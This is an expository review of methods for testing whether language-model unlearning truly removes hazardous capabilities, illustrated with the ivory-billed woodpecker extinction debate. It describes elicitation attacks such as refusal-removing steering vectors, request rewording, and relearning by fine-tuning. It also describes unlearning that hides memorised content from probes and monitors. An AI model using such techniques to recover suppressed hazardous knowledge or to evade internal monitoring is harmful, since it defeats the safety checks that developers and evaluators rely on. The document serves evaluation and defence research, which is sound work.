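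A single target answer doesn't cover other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore drew 100 or 500 answers per prompt and counted any that contained a key term. The average error for the most revealing prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they tested just one model and 10,000 prompts per topic.

The forecasts tended to overestimate. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) trace this kind of bias to how the method ranks scores. The highest test score is, on average, rarer than the method assumes, so the fitted line rises too steeply. They don't consider the overestimation a reliable safety margin because its size depends on the number of prompts and the shape of the tail.

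Other researchers have since worked on the method's weak points. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead of one fixed answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a way to estimate the probability of rare behaviours across prompts without access to the model's weights.

### Sampling from a worse-behaved model

To estimate an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 by ordinary sampling, a tester needs around a million answers. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by importance sampling. They draw answers from a second model, Q, that misbehaves more often, and then correct for the difference. If P is the model under test and h(x) is 1 for a successful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

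(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

Suppose half of Q's answers succeed, and each successful answer is 5,000 times less likely under P. Then 500 samples from Q yield about 250 successes. Weighting each success by 1/5,000 and dividing the total by 500 gives an estimated success rate of 0.0001 for P. If we had instead drawn 500 samples from P, we would most likely have seen no successes.

Angell and colleagues built Q by adding a vector to the model's hidden activity to make it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the refusals. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand under the rewording most likely to draw a harmful answer. An estimate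 for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability for another.

Forecasts from 30% of the rewordings closely matched the highest risks among the other 70%. But the rewordings appear to have been split individually at random, in which case nearly every held-out request closely resembled several used for the forecast. Forecasting the risk of such requests is much easier than forecasting the risk of an unfamiliar kind of request.

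Choosing Q is harder for an unlearned model. A vector that removes refusals will not help much if the unlearning method scrambled the model's activity on the topic. The model before unlearning is an obvious candidate, since it still has the capability. But if the unlearned model succeeds mainly in ways that Q rarely produces, a limited sample will usually miss those successes and give an estimate that is too low.

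### Moving samples towards promising answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare successes without a second model. The method is adapted from molecular simulation, where events of interest, such as two proteins binding, are also rare. It starts N answers, each with weight 1/N, and pauses them all after a few tokens. It then groups the partial answers by how promising they look and gives each group about the same number of continuations, copying some partial answers and dropping others. The continuations in a group share that group's total weight equally. After several rounds, the estimate is the sum of the weights of the successful answers.

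If 2 of 100 partial answers look promising, they have a total weight of 0.02. After reallocation, that weight is divided among 50 continuations, so each has a weight of 0.0004. A success among them adds 0.0004 to the estimate instead of 0.01, which compensates for the extra attempts. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the partial answers are grouped.

Bad grouping still makes individual estimates useless. Liu and colleagues estimated the probability that a small story-writing model would produce a toxic continuation, which direct sampling put at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run used 14,336 samples. Direct sampling with that many would find no toxic continuations about 84% of the time. When they grouped partial answers at random, 91% of runs returned zero. When they grouped them first by the model's hidden features and later by the toxicity grader's score, the best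 version returned zero in 3% of runs, and its estimates averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵.

The close agreement is partly luck, because the reference value is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples. The estimates also varied between runs by more than their average, and the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, its average estimates were off by 14% to 26% for three types of harmful request, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. The probabilities being estimated ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, so this test did not cover very rare events.

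Weighted ensemble sampling also lets testers change the definition of success without sampling again, which is useful for unlearning, where they often disagree about what counts as a success. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after sampling and reused the same samples. Under the widest definition, the two methods that sample from a modified distribution gave estimates about 60% too low, while the versions of weighted ensemble sampling that used hidden features stayed within about 2%. The method's main weakness for unlearning is that it needs a signal of progress. If unlearning has disrupted the hidden features that used to precede a correct answer, grouping samples by those features may work no better than grouping them at random.

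### Bounds that don't depend on luck

All of these estimates can be wrong because of an unlucky sample. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower limit on the probability of harm that doesn't have this problem. The method treats the possible answers to one prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token, and searches first along branches that look likely to lead to harmful answers. Whenever the search reaches a harmful answer, the method adds that answer's exact probability to a running total. Different branches lead to different answers, so no answer is counted twice and the true probability of harm can't be lower than the total, even if the search is badly guided.

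In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful answers, which gave a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. A tree search with the same budget proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. The result depends on the grader, which only looked for certain terms.

The guarantee applies only to the lower bound, so it can only be used as evidence against extinction. A guaranteed upper bound would require the search to account for nearly all the harmless answers too, and there are far too many of them. The upper limit of 5.2% still comes from sampling.

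Refuting extinction under the working definition also requires the lower bound for the unlearned model to exceed an upper bound for the comparison model. When sampling puts the comparison model's upper bound at several percent, a lower bound of 4 in 10 million does not show whether the capability is extinct.

### Scoring estimates of rare events

Researchers also need a way to judge which estimation method is best, and the choice of score can decide the winner. An estimate of zero is a dangerous error if the capability survives, yet a score based on the logarithm of the estimate is undefined at zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that avoids this. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

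∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

with t running from q to p. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. If we ignore ε, a tenfold underestimate costs the same as a tenfold overestimate when α is 1.5, and 4.8 times as much when α is 2. For any α, the loss is smallest when the estimate equals the truth, so a method can't improve its expected score by deliberately exaggerating.

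Parulekar and Liu tested methods for estimating how often random inputs make a model rank a chosen token first, using transformers with one, two or four layers. They used about four billion samples to determine the true probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Two methods that search for triggering inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. The other two, QLD and the new GA-AMLS, work on the model's hidden activity. QLD tended to overestimate, while GA-AMLS was closer to the truth on average but more erratic. GA-AMLS scored best or nearly tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, and QLD scored best when underestimates were penalized more heavily.

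The second ranking is more relevant to hazardous knowledge, but the score requires the true probability. Testers can therefore use the score to choose a method on models where they know that probability, but not to check the method's estimate for a newly unlearned model.

### The weight of unseen kinds

Good-Turing estimation asks how often the next attempt will reveal something new. I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n attempts, the estimated probability that the next attempt shows a kind not yet seen is

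f₁/n.

Suppose testers make 400 attempts on an unlearned model and succeed nine times. Seven successes came through translation, one through a story and one through a quiz. Two routes worked exactly once, so the estimate is that 2/400, or 0.5%, of attempts should succeed by a route the testers haven't seen yet.

The formula works because rare kinds that happen to appear once are much like those that don't appear. A kind with probability p is missing from n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected weight of the unseen kinds. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so it adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the expected value of f₁/n. For small p, these contributions are almost equal.

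A single estimate can still be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a general guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n).

For 400 attempts and 95% confidence, the guaranteed margin of error is 26 percentage points. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but an estimate of 0.5% with a guaranteed margin that wide is not reassuring.

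If no attempt succeeds, f₁ is zero and so is the Good-Turing estimate, however many attempts the testers made, so the zero is not evidence of extinction. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate that shrinks as failures accumulate and is 0.75% after 400 of them. The Good-Turing estimate is also zero if every kind of success the testers have seen has occurred at least twice. That is slightly better evidence that they have found the common routes, but it also means the capability is present.

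Software testers have partly solved this problem by counting every kind of behaviour, not just errors, as a species. If a program has never crashed, its first crash will be a new kind of behaviour, so the probability of a crash can't exceed the probability of something new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore uses the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. Similarly, someone testing for a capability could sort 400 failed answers into refusals, evasions, particular wrong answers and so on. If 12 kinds appeared once, the chance that the next answer is of a new kind would be about 3%, and the chance that it is a first success would be no higher.

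This bound is only an estimate, and it depends on how the testers define a kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) applied Good-Turing reasoning to recordings from motion sensors. When they divided the 14 activities in the same recordings into 44 and then 78 states, the share of probability in poorly covered states rose. In the unlearning example, a tester who counts all failures as one kind gets zero again, while one who counts every differently worded answer as a new kind gets nearly 100%.

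Ordinary Good-Turing estimates also assume that testers fix the number of attempts in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound on the probability of unseen failures that stays valid no matter when testers stop.

### An unusual route to the capability

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the tail forecast. The line must stay straight as far as the number of prompts being forecast, and the test prompts must include the kinds that will score highest later. Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment prompts from the same source and didn't study what happens when the two differ.

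Suppose in the earlier example that one prompt in 50,000 uses an unusual format that gets around the unlearning and elicits the capability half the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of containing none of these. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary prompts, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is still 1.7%. But a set of 100,000 will contain two of the unusual prompts on average, and the true figure will most likely be 50%. The unusual format breaks both assumptions because it is missing from the test set and causes a jump in the tail.

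Schwarzer and Niekum built a similar case in which a model had to keep a password secret. Highly effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. As they intended, the forecast was too low. They also took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

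Unlearning probably makes such jumps more common. Developers train against the phrasings in their forget set, which lowers the elicitation probability for those and similar prompts but may barely change it for very different ones. Prompts would then fall into two groups, and a test set that resembles the forget set would sample only the suppressed group. RULE improved much less on questions outside its training set, which may be a sign of this. The risk remains even if the test prompts resemble future ones overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of scores can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have extremes that are arbitrarily far apart.

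Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it until its highest scores fall on the forecast line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. For an unlearned model, this training might make forecasts more reliable on familiar kinds of prompt. But it would also train the model against the score that testers rely on, so they advise checking the result with measurements not used in training.

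Good-Turing estimates have the same limitation. They cover unseen kinds of success that could turn up in the stream of prompts the testers are sampling, but not kinds that only a different stream would produce.

Testers can reduce the problem by sampling unusual languages, formats and styles separately and making a forecast for each, since one rare style among thousands of ordinary prompts has little effect on a single forecast for all of them. They also need the same forecasts for the comparison model. Even successful forecasts can be wrong by a factor of ten, so a difference between the models smaller than that is weak evidence in either direction. If the forecast for the unlearned model is hundreds of times higher than for the comparison model, the testers have good reason to doubt the extinction and run the larger test. Equal forecasts would show only that the two models look alike on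 the kinds of prompt the testers included.

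## Why can a capability look absent after unlearning when it is not?

Unlearning can make a capability harder to elicit with a particular prompt without removing it, so the prompt's earlier success rate can mislead testers when they interpret later failures. Suppose a prompt used to elicit the capability 30% of the time. If that rate still held for a surviving capability, twenty straight failures would have a probability of about 0.08%, and a tester who started from even odds would put the probability of survival at about 0.08% too. But suppose a surviving capability would now appear only 0.1% of the time on that prompt, though other methods could still elicit it. Twenty failures would then be almost certain even if the capability had survived, and the same tester would put the probability of survival at 49.5%.

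A capability can look absent after unlearning because developers adjust the model until it fails the kind of prompt that testers use, though other prompts may still elicit it. Similarly, if a bird that people used to see every morning became nocturnal, daytime surveys would miss it, and the old sightings would make a year without any look like strong evidence of extinction. Trapping had a milder effect of this kind on New Zealand's possums, because it removed the bold ones first. The loss-based unlearning methods in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) suppressed only the phrasings they had trained against. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes the general point that forgetting on one set of questions is limited evidence about other ways to reach the same information.

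We therefore can't use the detection probability from before unlearning to estimate the probability afterwards. To estimate the new probability, we need to know what unlearning does inside a model and which kinds of search still work.

### Knowledge with no path to the output

Gao and colleagues found that unlearned image classifiers kept informative hidden features. They also showed that they could make a classifier pass the usual test by adjusting only its final layer. This brought accuracy on the forgotten classes close to zero and kept it high on the rest, but left the features underneath unchanged.

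The group that introduced leak@k has since described how a language model could do the same. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, start from the last step of the computation, where the model turns a hidden vector R into logits:

V = WR + b.

Suppose the model encodes a fact along some direction v in the hidden vector R, and every entry of Wv is the same number. Moving R along v then adds the same amount to every logit. That amount cancels when the model converts logits into probabilities, so the fact has no effect on the next-token probabilities. Anyone who can inspect R can still find the fact there. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the leakage at the output can be zero while the amount of information in R is as large as we like, because the leakage depends on W and the information in R depends on the layers before it. They do not show that any unlearning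 method produces this kind of hiding.

Researchers tested whether unlearned models still held forgotten information by attaching a new decoder to each layer of several such models. They trained each decoder on 80% of the forgotten questions to turn its layer's activity into written answers, then tested it on the other 20%. One question from a news benchmark asked what year an entertainer had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. Decoders attached three layers before the end gave the correct year, 2005, for all three models. Across the benchmarks, most unlearning methods leaked more forgotten information from some hidden layers than from the output.

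These decoders might recover some answers without using knowledge stored in the model. TOFU's 400 forgotten questions concern only 20 authors, so a random split would put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets, and the decoder could learn about the test answers from the training answers. Training the same decoder on a model that was never trained on these authors would show how large this effect is. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends the same comparison for internal evidence in general, and also asks whether the remaining difference from a retrained model is random or structured.

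### Further training as a search

A relearning test gives the unlearned model a little more training and checks whether the capability returns. This training may reconnect the model's hidden activity to its output. How to interpret the capability's return depends on the training material.

| Training material | What a return suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The forgotten material | Traces survived, if it returns faster than a new model learns it | The training may teach the material anew |
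| Other facts from the forget set | The model was hiding the tested facts | The facts may give one another away |
| Harmless data without the tested facts | The suppression was easy to disturb | A failure to return is weak evidence of removal |

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) concerns the last kind. It reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after training on separate, harmless data, whereas a model retrained without that content ideally would not recover it.

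Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a measure for the first kind. If E(t) is the model's error on the forgotten data after t training steps and E* is the lowest error that training can reach, the delay is

Σ (E(t) − E*),

summed over the steps. Suppose E* is zero and an unlearned model's error falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and then to 0, while a model that never learned the material goes through 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The delays are 1.1 and 2.3. The two models look equally ignorant before the training starts, and only the delay separates them.

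Tran and Woo want unlearning to make the delay as long as possible. Under the working definition of extinction, the delay only needs to match the comparison model's, and a much longer one is suspicious. Tran and Woo's own theory suggests why, since its upper limit on the delay is the remaining error multiplied by a "condition number" that describes how difficult the model is to optimise. A developer could therefore lengthen the delay by making the model hard to train, without removing the knowledge.

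### Training on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, raised the same objection to relearning time and designed a test that also avoids re-teaching. They count a fact as removed only if the weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, had the fact been different. For example, after a model unlearns that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, nobody should be able to tell from the weights whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

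Researchers gathered facts, such as the years of historical events, for which knowing one helps little in guessing another. They used three unlearning methods to try to remove these facts from Llama 3 8B, then retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Accuracy on those 157 rose to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining.

The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge had survived even after allowing for them. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still show a "recovery" of 36% by guessing. In that case, a recovery of 88% would mean that the unlearned model had regained about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

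Deeb and Roger also ran the test on cases where they knew whether the model had the knowledge. They invented a list of people with random birth years. A model that had never seen the list scored at most 31.2% on the held-back names after training on the others, so learning some of the birth years did little to help it guess the rest. They then taught a model the list by adjusting only the first half of its layers, and unlearned it by adjusting only the second half, which left the knowledge in place. Accuracy dropped from 98% to 32%, but retraining on some of the names brought it back to 92% on the others.

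The test can still miss hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if each fact is hidden in a separate part of the network, since exposing one would not expose the others. It also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which don't divide into unrelated facts. And one unsuccessful training run is weak evidence of removal, because the result depends on the training settings. When they tested a method designed to resist fine-tuning, they had to search an unusually wide range of learning rates and training lengths before accuracy returned to the level of the fine-tuned original.

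### What returned in the 2026 tests

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared relearning across 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The unlearning targeted the biology and hacking parts of WMDP. They gave each version the same short training on 50 documents from that material.

| State after unlearning | Methods | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly changed | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | −0.002 to 0.006 |
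| Changed on the topic, otherwise working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.059 to 0.302 |
| Collapsed | GA, GD, LoKU+FILA | 0.000 to 0.012 |

By a rough estimate, 50 documents restored nearly all the accuracy that RMU and Adaptive-RMU had removed. The collapsed models fell to about the 25% chance level, a relative drop of roughly 55%, so the original accuracy must have been near 0.56. RMU had lowered it by 48%, or about 0.27, and Adaptive-RMU by 54%, or about 0.30. The RMU model regained 0.274 and the Adaptive-RMU model 0.302.

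A small regain in accuracy can easily be mistaken for successful removal. The three models that hardly changed regained almost nothing because they had lost almost nothing, while the collapsed models regained little because they could no longer do much at all. The collapsed models' perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, had risen by a factor of about 100 to 1,000. A tester who ranked the 11 models by regained accuracy alone, smallest regain first, would put these two groups ahead of all the others.

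Ataee and Triantafillou used a single training budget and expect that stronger training would recover more from every model. Some of RMU's gain may also be new learning from the 50 documents. We can't use the unchanged models to estimate how much, because they had already learned the material.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' relearning results show both effects. They measured how closely models could reproduce forgotten news articles, on a scale where the original model scored 56.3. SURE and SAM had lowered this score to 0.0, but brief training on a small part of the forgotten material raised it to 39.5 and 41.3, respectively. After the same training, the models from GradDiff and SimNPO scored 73.2 and 78.9, well above the original, so the training must have taught them some of the text. *SoK* (2026) did compare its models with a retrained baseline, and found that after recovery tests every method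 except fine-tuning differed significantly from it.

The fastest return in these studies took one training step. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a network of 810,496 parameters to memorise a secret, then edited it until the secret was very improbable. When they retrained it on the secret, the probability passed 0.90 after one step for one kind of edit, and after two or three for the others. But they also list two steps for the unedited network, which already produced the secret with near certainty, so differences of a step or two mean little. They give no step count for a network that never held the secret. Without that comparison, a quick return is only weak evidence that something survived the edit, particularly in a network this small with so short a secret.

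In a second test, Rupa and Andy compared the edited network with one that started from random weights and had never had the secret. They trained both only on background text that never contained the secret. Over 50 steps, the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 in the edited network and below 0.016 in the other. On that test, the secret was no easier to obtain from the edited network than from the one that never had it.

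### Erased concepts in image generators

Tests of image generators also focus on outputs. Tran and Woo describe the usual tests, which score how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones as a group and use detectors to judge how harmful the pictures are. Both results can improve while the concept remains in the weights.

An erased concept can return by accident, without an attack on the model, as Gao and colleagues mention. Suppose a company erases a cartoon character from its image generator and finds that no prompt produces it any more. A customer then fine-tunes the generator on photographs of furniture, and the character reappears. The furniture could hardly have taught the model to draw the character, so the company's tests must have missed a capability that was still there. If the photographs had included the character on a child's bedspread, the company would first have to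 give the same fine-tuning to a generator that never learned the character, to check whether the photographs alone could teach it.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Probes of hidden activity can reveal differences that don't appear in the output, without retraining the model. In their clearest example, Rupa and Andy took a network that had memorised a set of secrets and trained it to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" network that had never memorised them. The imitator's chance of producing a secret fell to about 3 in 100,000, and it predicted ordinary text as well as before. A linear probe could still tell memorised openings from control openings with 92% accuracy in the imitator, compared with at most 66% in the teacher.

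Information that a probe can read may not help anyone who wants the capability. Rupa and Andy's probe detects a sign that a network once memorised a passage, but it doesn't recover the passage. They also found that this sign is largely separate from whatever produces the text. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, they removed the direction that the probe relied on from the hidden activity at one layer. The probe's advantage over its control at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, yet the model recited the memorised texts almost as readily as before. If a trace can disappear while the ability remains, it could presumably also remain after the ability has gone. Decoders that write out answers, like those of Reisizadeh and colleagues, are closer to a real elicitation.

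Probes also need controls because some of what they detect was not learned. Averaged over layers, the probe's advantage was 0.32 in Pythia-70M and 0.19 in an untrained copy with random weights.

A probe that finds nothing may be too weak to detect the capability. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes get low accuracy on RMU models even though people have recovered the knowledge with adversarial prompts. Reisizadeh and colleagues used more flexible decoders and recovered substantial hazardous knowledge from the hidden layers of an RMU model.

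Unlearning may also move the signal to where the original probe can't detect it. Rupa and Andy developed an unlearning method that trains a model against a probe of its activity at the last token of a passage. Afterwards, a new probe that averaged the activity over all the tokens could still identify memorised passages with up to 96% accuracy. When they also trained against the averaged signal, the accuracy of linear probes in the middle layers fell to about chance, but the best non-linear classifier there still reached 79%.

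The signal may also have reversed. After the same kind of training on the tiny network, one probe was right only 18.9% of the time on a two-way choice. Reversing every answer gives 81.1%, so the classes were still easy to tell apart, although the original figure alone would make the erasure look complete. Rupa and Andy therefore report the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is larger. This correction makes even a useless probe look better than chance. In their simulation, a useless probe tested on seven sequences averaged 66% after correction. The fair baseline is the same procedure run on randomly shuffled labels.

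No single internal measurement seems to predict recovery across all kinds of attack. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between a model's hidden activity on a question about a concept and its activity on the same question with the concept's name disguised. These differences tend to point the same way for concepts the model knows and to scatter for concepts it doesn't. After unlearning, models with more scatter were harder to prompt into recalling the concept with examples (a correlation of −0.51). But models with more scatter on related measures were easier to attack with optimised prompts (+0.45) or by steering the hidden activity (+0.48).

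Among the 11 models that Ataee and Triantafillou retrained, those whose internal sensitivity to the forgotten material had changed most tended to regain more of it (rank correlation 0.65), so a large internal change also doesn't mean that a method removed more.

### Why a thousand failures can count as one

All of these mechanisms make failures occur together. If unlearning has cut the path from a fact to the output, every ordinary question about the fact fails for the same reason, so the bounds for independent attempts no longer apply.

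An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that if the capability survives, there is a 40% chance that unlearning has blocked every prompt of the kind the testers use. Otherwise, each prompt has a 1% chance of eliciting it. The probability that n prompts all fail is then

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.99ⁿ.

If the capability survives, a thousand prompts will all miss it with probability 0.40003. They therefore provide almost exactly as much evidence as a single survey with a 60% chance of finding it. The table starts from a 50% chance that the capability survived.

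| Evidence | Probability of survival |
|---|---|
| 1,000 failed prompts, if they were independent | 0.004% |
| 100 failed prompts, with the 40% chance of a block | 38% |
| 1,000 failed prompts, with the same chance | 29% |
| 2,000 failed prompts, with the same chance | 29% |
| 1,000 failed prompts and one failed relearning test | 11% |

The last row assumes that the relearning test would find 70% of the surviving capabilities that the prompts can't reach. This test lowers the probability substantially, while the second thousand prompts don't lower it at all. Even a poor test that found only 30% of them would lower it to 22%. A second test's value depends on how likely it is to find a capability that the first test missed, which can be very different from its usual success rate. A second set of prompts might elicit most surviving capabilities and still add nothing, if it elicits the same ones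 as the first set.

The 40% is the most important number in this calculation, and we can't estimate it from the failed prompts. *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, by Che, Casper and colleagues, provides some evidence about how failures cluster. They tested eight methods for removing harmful capabilities against ten attacks, five that searched for effective inputs and five that altered the model's weights or hidden activity. A few underlying dimensions described how well the models resisted the attacks, so ten attacks provide much less than ten independent pieces of evidence.

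Che and colleagues also found that the success rates of attacks that alter the model helped produce estimates for held-out input attacks that erred on the high side. This is a practical reason to include relearning in the tests even when outsiders will only be able to send prompts, because if a few steps of training bring a capability back, some untested prompt may reach it too. In their experiments, 50 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the leading unlearning methods.

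Different kinds of tests can miss a capability for the same reason. A collapsed model answers no prompts correctly and regains almost nothing from brief training, so both prompting and retraining suggest that the capability is gone. They would also suggest that the model had lost arithmetic or French grammar, and longer training that repaired the model might restore the capability along with everything else. Before counting the two failures as separate evidence, testers should check that the same brief training can still teach the model something else.

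## When is an apparent success not evidence that the capability survived?

By early 2005, nobody had conclusively documented the ivory-billed woodpecker in continental North America since 1944. That April, Fitzpatrick, Lammertink and colleagues announced in *Ivory-Billed Woodpecker (Campephilus principalis) Persists in Continental North America* that at least one male was alive in the swamp forests of eastern Arkansas. They had seven brief sightings from 2004 and 2005, all within 3 km of one another, and a video of a large woodpecker fleeing from a canoe. The bird is visible for four seconds, small and blurred.

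The obvious alternative is the pileated woodpecker, a slightly smaller, similar-looking bird that is common in the same forests. Fitzpatrick and colleagues relied on the bird's size in the video and on the white rear edge of its wings, which is dark on a pileated. Critics replied that the video most likely shows an ordinary pileated. *Did I See an Ivory-Billed Woodpecker?* (Johnson, Hostetler and Main) lists another 14 first-hand observations reported from Florida and 16 from Louisiana. Only one of them mentions the white bill that gives the species its name, and a colleague wrote that report after the observer had died.

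The Arkansas team searched 41 square kilometres intensively and found no occupied roost holes. Extensive later searches for the ivory-billed woodpecker produced no further sightings (Roberts and Jarić, *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds*, 2016). In September 2021 the US government proposed removing the bird from the endangered list as extinct, then postponed the decision (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Service Announces 6-Month Extension on Final Decision for the Ivory-billed Woodpecker*, 2022). In October 2023 it delisted 21 other species but not the woodpecker, although the Fish and Wildlife Service had judged the possible sightings inconclusive or mistaken, according to the Arkansas radio station KUAF (2023).

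More searching makes observers less likely to miss a surviving species, but it also produces more false sightings. Dozens of observers worked in the Arkansas forests for 14 months and met pileated woodpeckers almost daily. If they had 10,000 such encounters and mistook one in 2,000 for an ivory-bill (both numbers are invented), they would report about five ivory-bills in a forest that had none. Similarly, more testing of a model makes testers less likely to miss a surviving capability, but it also produces more false successes.

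### Why two models of one record disagree

The gap tests treat every sighting as valid, so the analyst must either discard doubtful sightings or accept them as certain. *Uncertain sightings and the extinction of the Ivory-Billed Woodpecker* (Solow, Smith and colleagues, 2012) gives a way to include them as doubtful. Its model assumes that valid and invalid sightings occur independently, each at a constant rate, and that only invalid ones can continue after extinction. For the woodpecker's 39 certain and 29 uncertain sightings between 1897 and 2010, the Bayes factor in favour of extinction was 4.03, which raises a 50% prior probability of extinction to 80%. The most likely extinction dates clustered around 1944, 1952 and 1988.

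In that record, every uncertain sighting came after the last certain one. Solow and Beet (2014), in *On uncertain sightings and inference about extinction*, thought this was an artefact. They let the two kinds of sighting overlap in time and tried two models. In the first, here called "shared-rate", certain sightings and valid uncertain ones come from the same process. In the second, here called "separate-rate", certain sightings have their own rate. The evidence favoured extinction only under the separate-rate model.

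Suppose, for example, that a species has ten certain sightings in the first 50 years of a record and ten uncertain ones in the last 50. Under the shared-rate model, all 20 fit a surviving species well, because they arrive at a steady rate of one every five years. If the species died out in year 50, the ten uncertain sightings are all false. The model treats false sightings as equally likely throughout the century, so the chance that all ten fall in the second half is 1 in 1,024. At the best-fitting rates, the record is about 1,000 times as probable if the species survived as if it died out in year 50.

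Under the separate-rate model, a surviving species should have kept producing certain sightings. If it did survive, the chance that all ten fall in the first half is again 1 in 1,024, which now counts against survival. The late cluster of uncertain sightings is equally improbable whether or not the species survived, so it doesn't favour either conclusion. The same 20 sightings therefore favour extinction by about 1,000 to 1.

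The choice between the models depends on how people made the certain sightings. If these were mostly specimens shot by collectors, they would have stopped when collecting stopped, whether or not any birds remained, so the lack of later ones is little evidence of extinction. But if people would have kept taking clear photographs of any surviving birds, the absence of such photographs is strong evidence that none survive. The second assumption seems more reasonable for the woodpecker now that so many people carry cameras.

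The estimate also depends on whether sighting rates are allowed to change over time. In *Inferring extinction date of a species using non-homogeneous Poisson processes*, Kodikara, Demirhan and colleagues (2020) calculated the probability that the woodpecker was extinct by 1948. It was 97% using only the certain sightings and a constant rate, 75% when they added the uncertain sightings, and 38% when they also let the rates change. They found that uncertain sightings became more frequent before the estimated extinction date, probably because of publicity. But even in their most flexible model, there is a 95% probability that the extinction occurred between 1939 and 1956, which would make the Arkansas sightings false.

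### Scoring sightings or sorting them

Another approach is to score each sighting's reliability. Roberts and Jarić scored physical evidence between 0.8 and 0.9, sightings that experts accepted between 0.6 and 0.8, and controversial ones between 0.1 and 0.4. Whether the woodpecker's survival was still plausible depended on these scores. With every score at the top of its range, its estimated extinction date was 2005 with an upper bound of 2010, a year after the record ended, but with every score at the bottom, the date was 1987 and the upper bound 1993.

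Lee, Bowman and Roberts (2017), in *Are extinction opinions extinct?*, asked whether it is worth having experts score sightings. Five experts had rated 32 alleged sightings of the Barbary lion in Algeria and Morocco between 1895 and 1956. Ratings should fall after an extinction, because every later sighting is false, but these rose after about 1930. Lee and colleagues suspect that cameras and living witnesses made later reports more convincing. When they replaced the experts' scores with random ones, the results hardly changed for the lion or for three bird species. They recommend sorting sightings into certain and uncertain by a rule that leaves little room for opinion.

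Their model may have made this result likely, because it assumes that the scores of uncertain sightings follow the same pattern whether or not the species is extinct. That assumption limits how much good scores could contribute. Still, their advice is compatible with Roberts and Jarić's results, where the large shift came from the weight given to doubtful sightings as a class rather than from fine distinctions among them.

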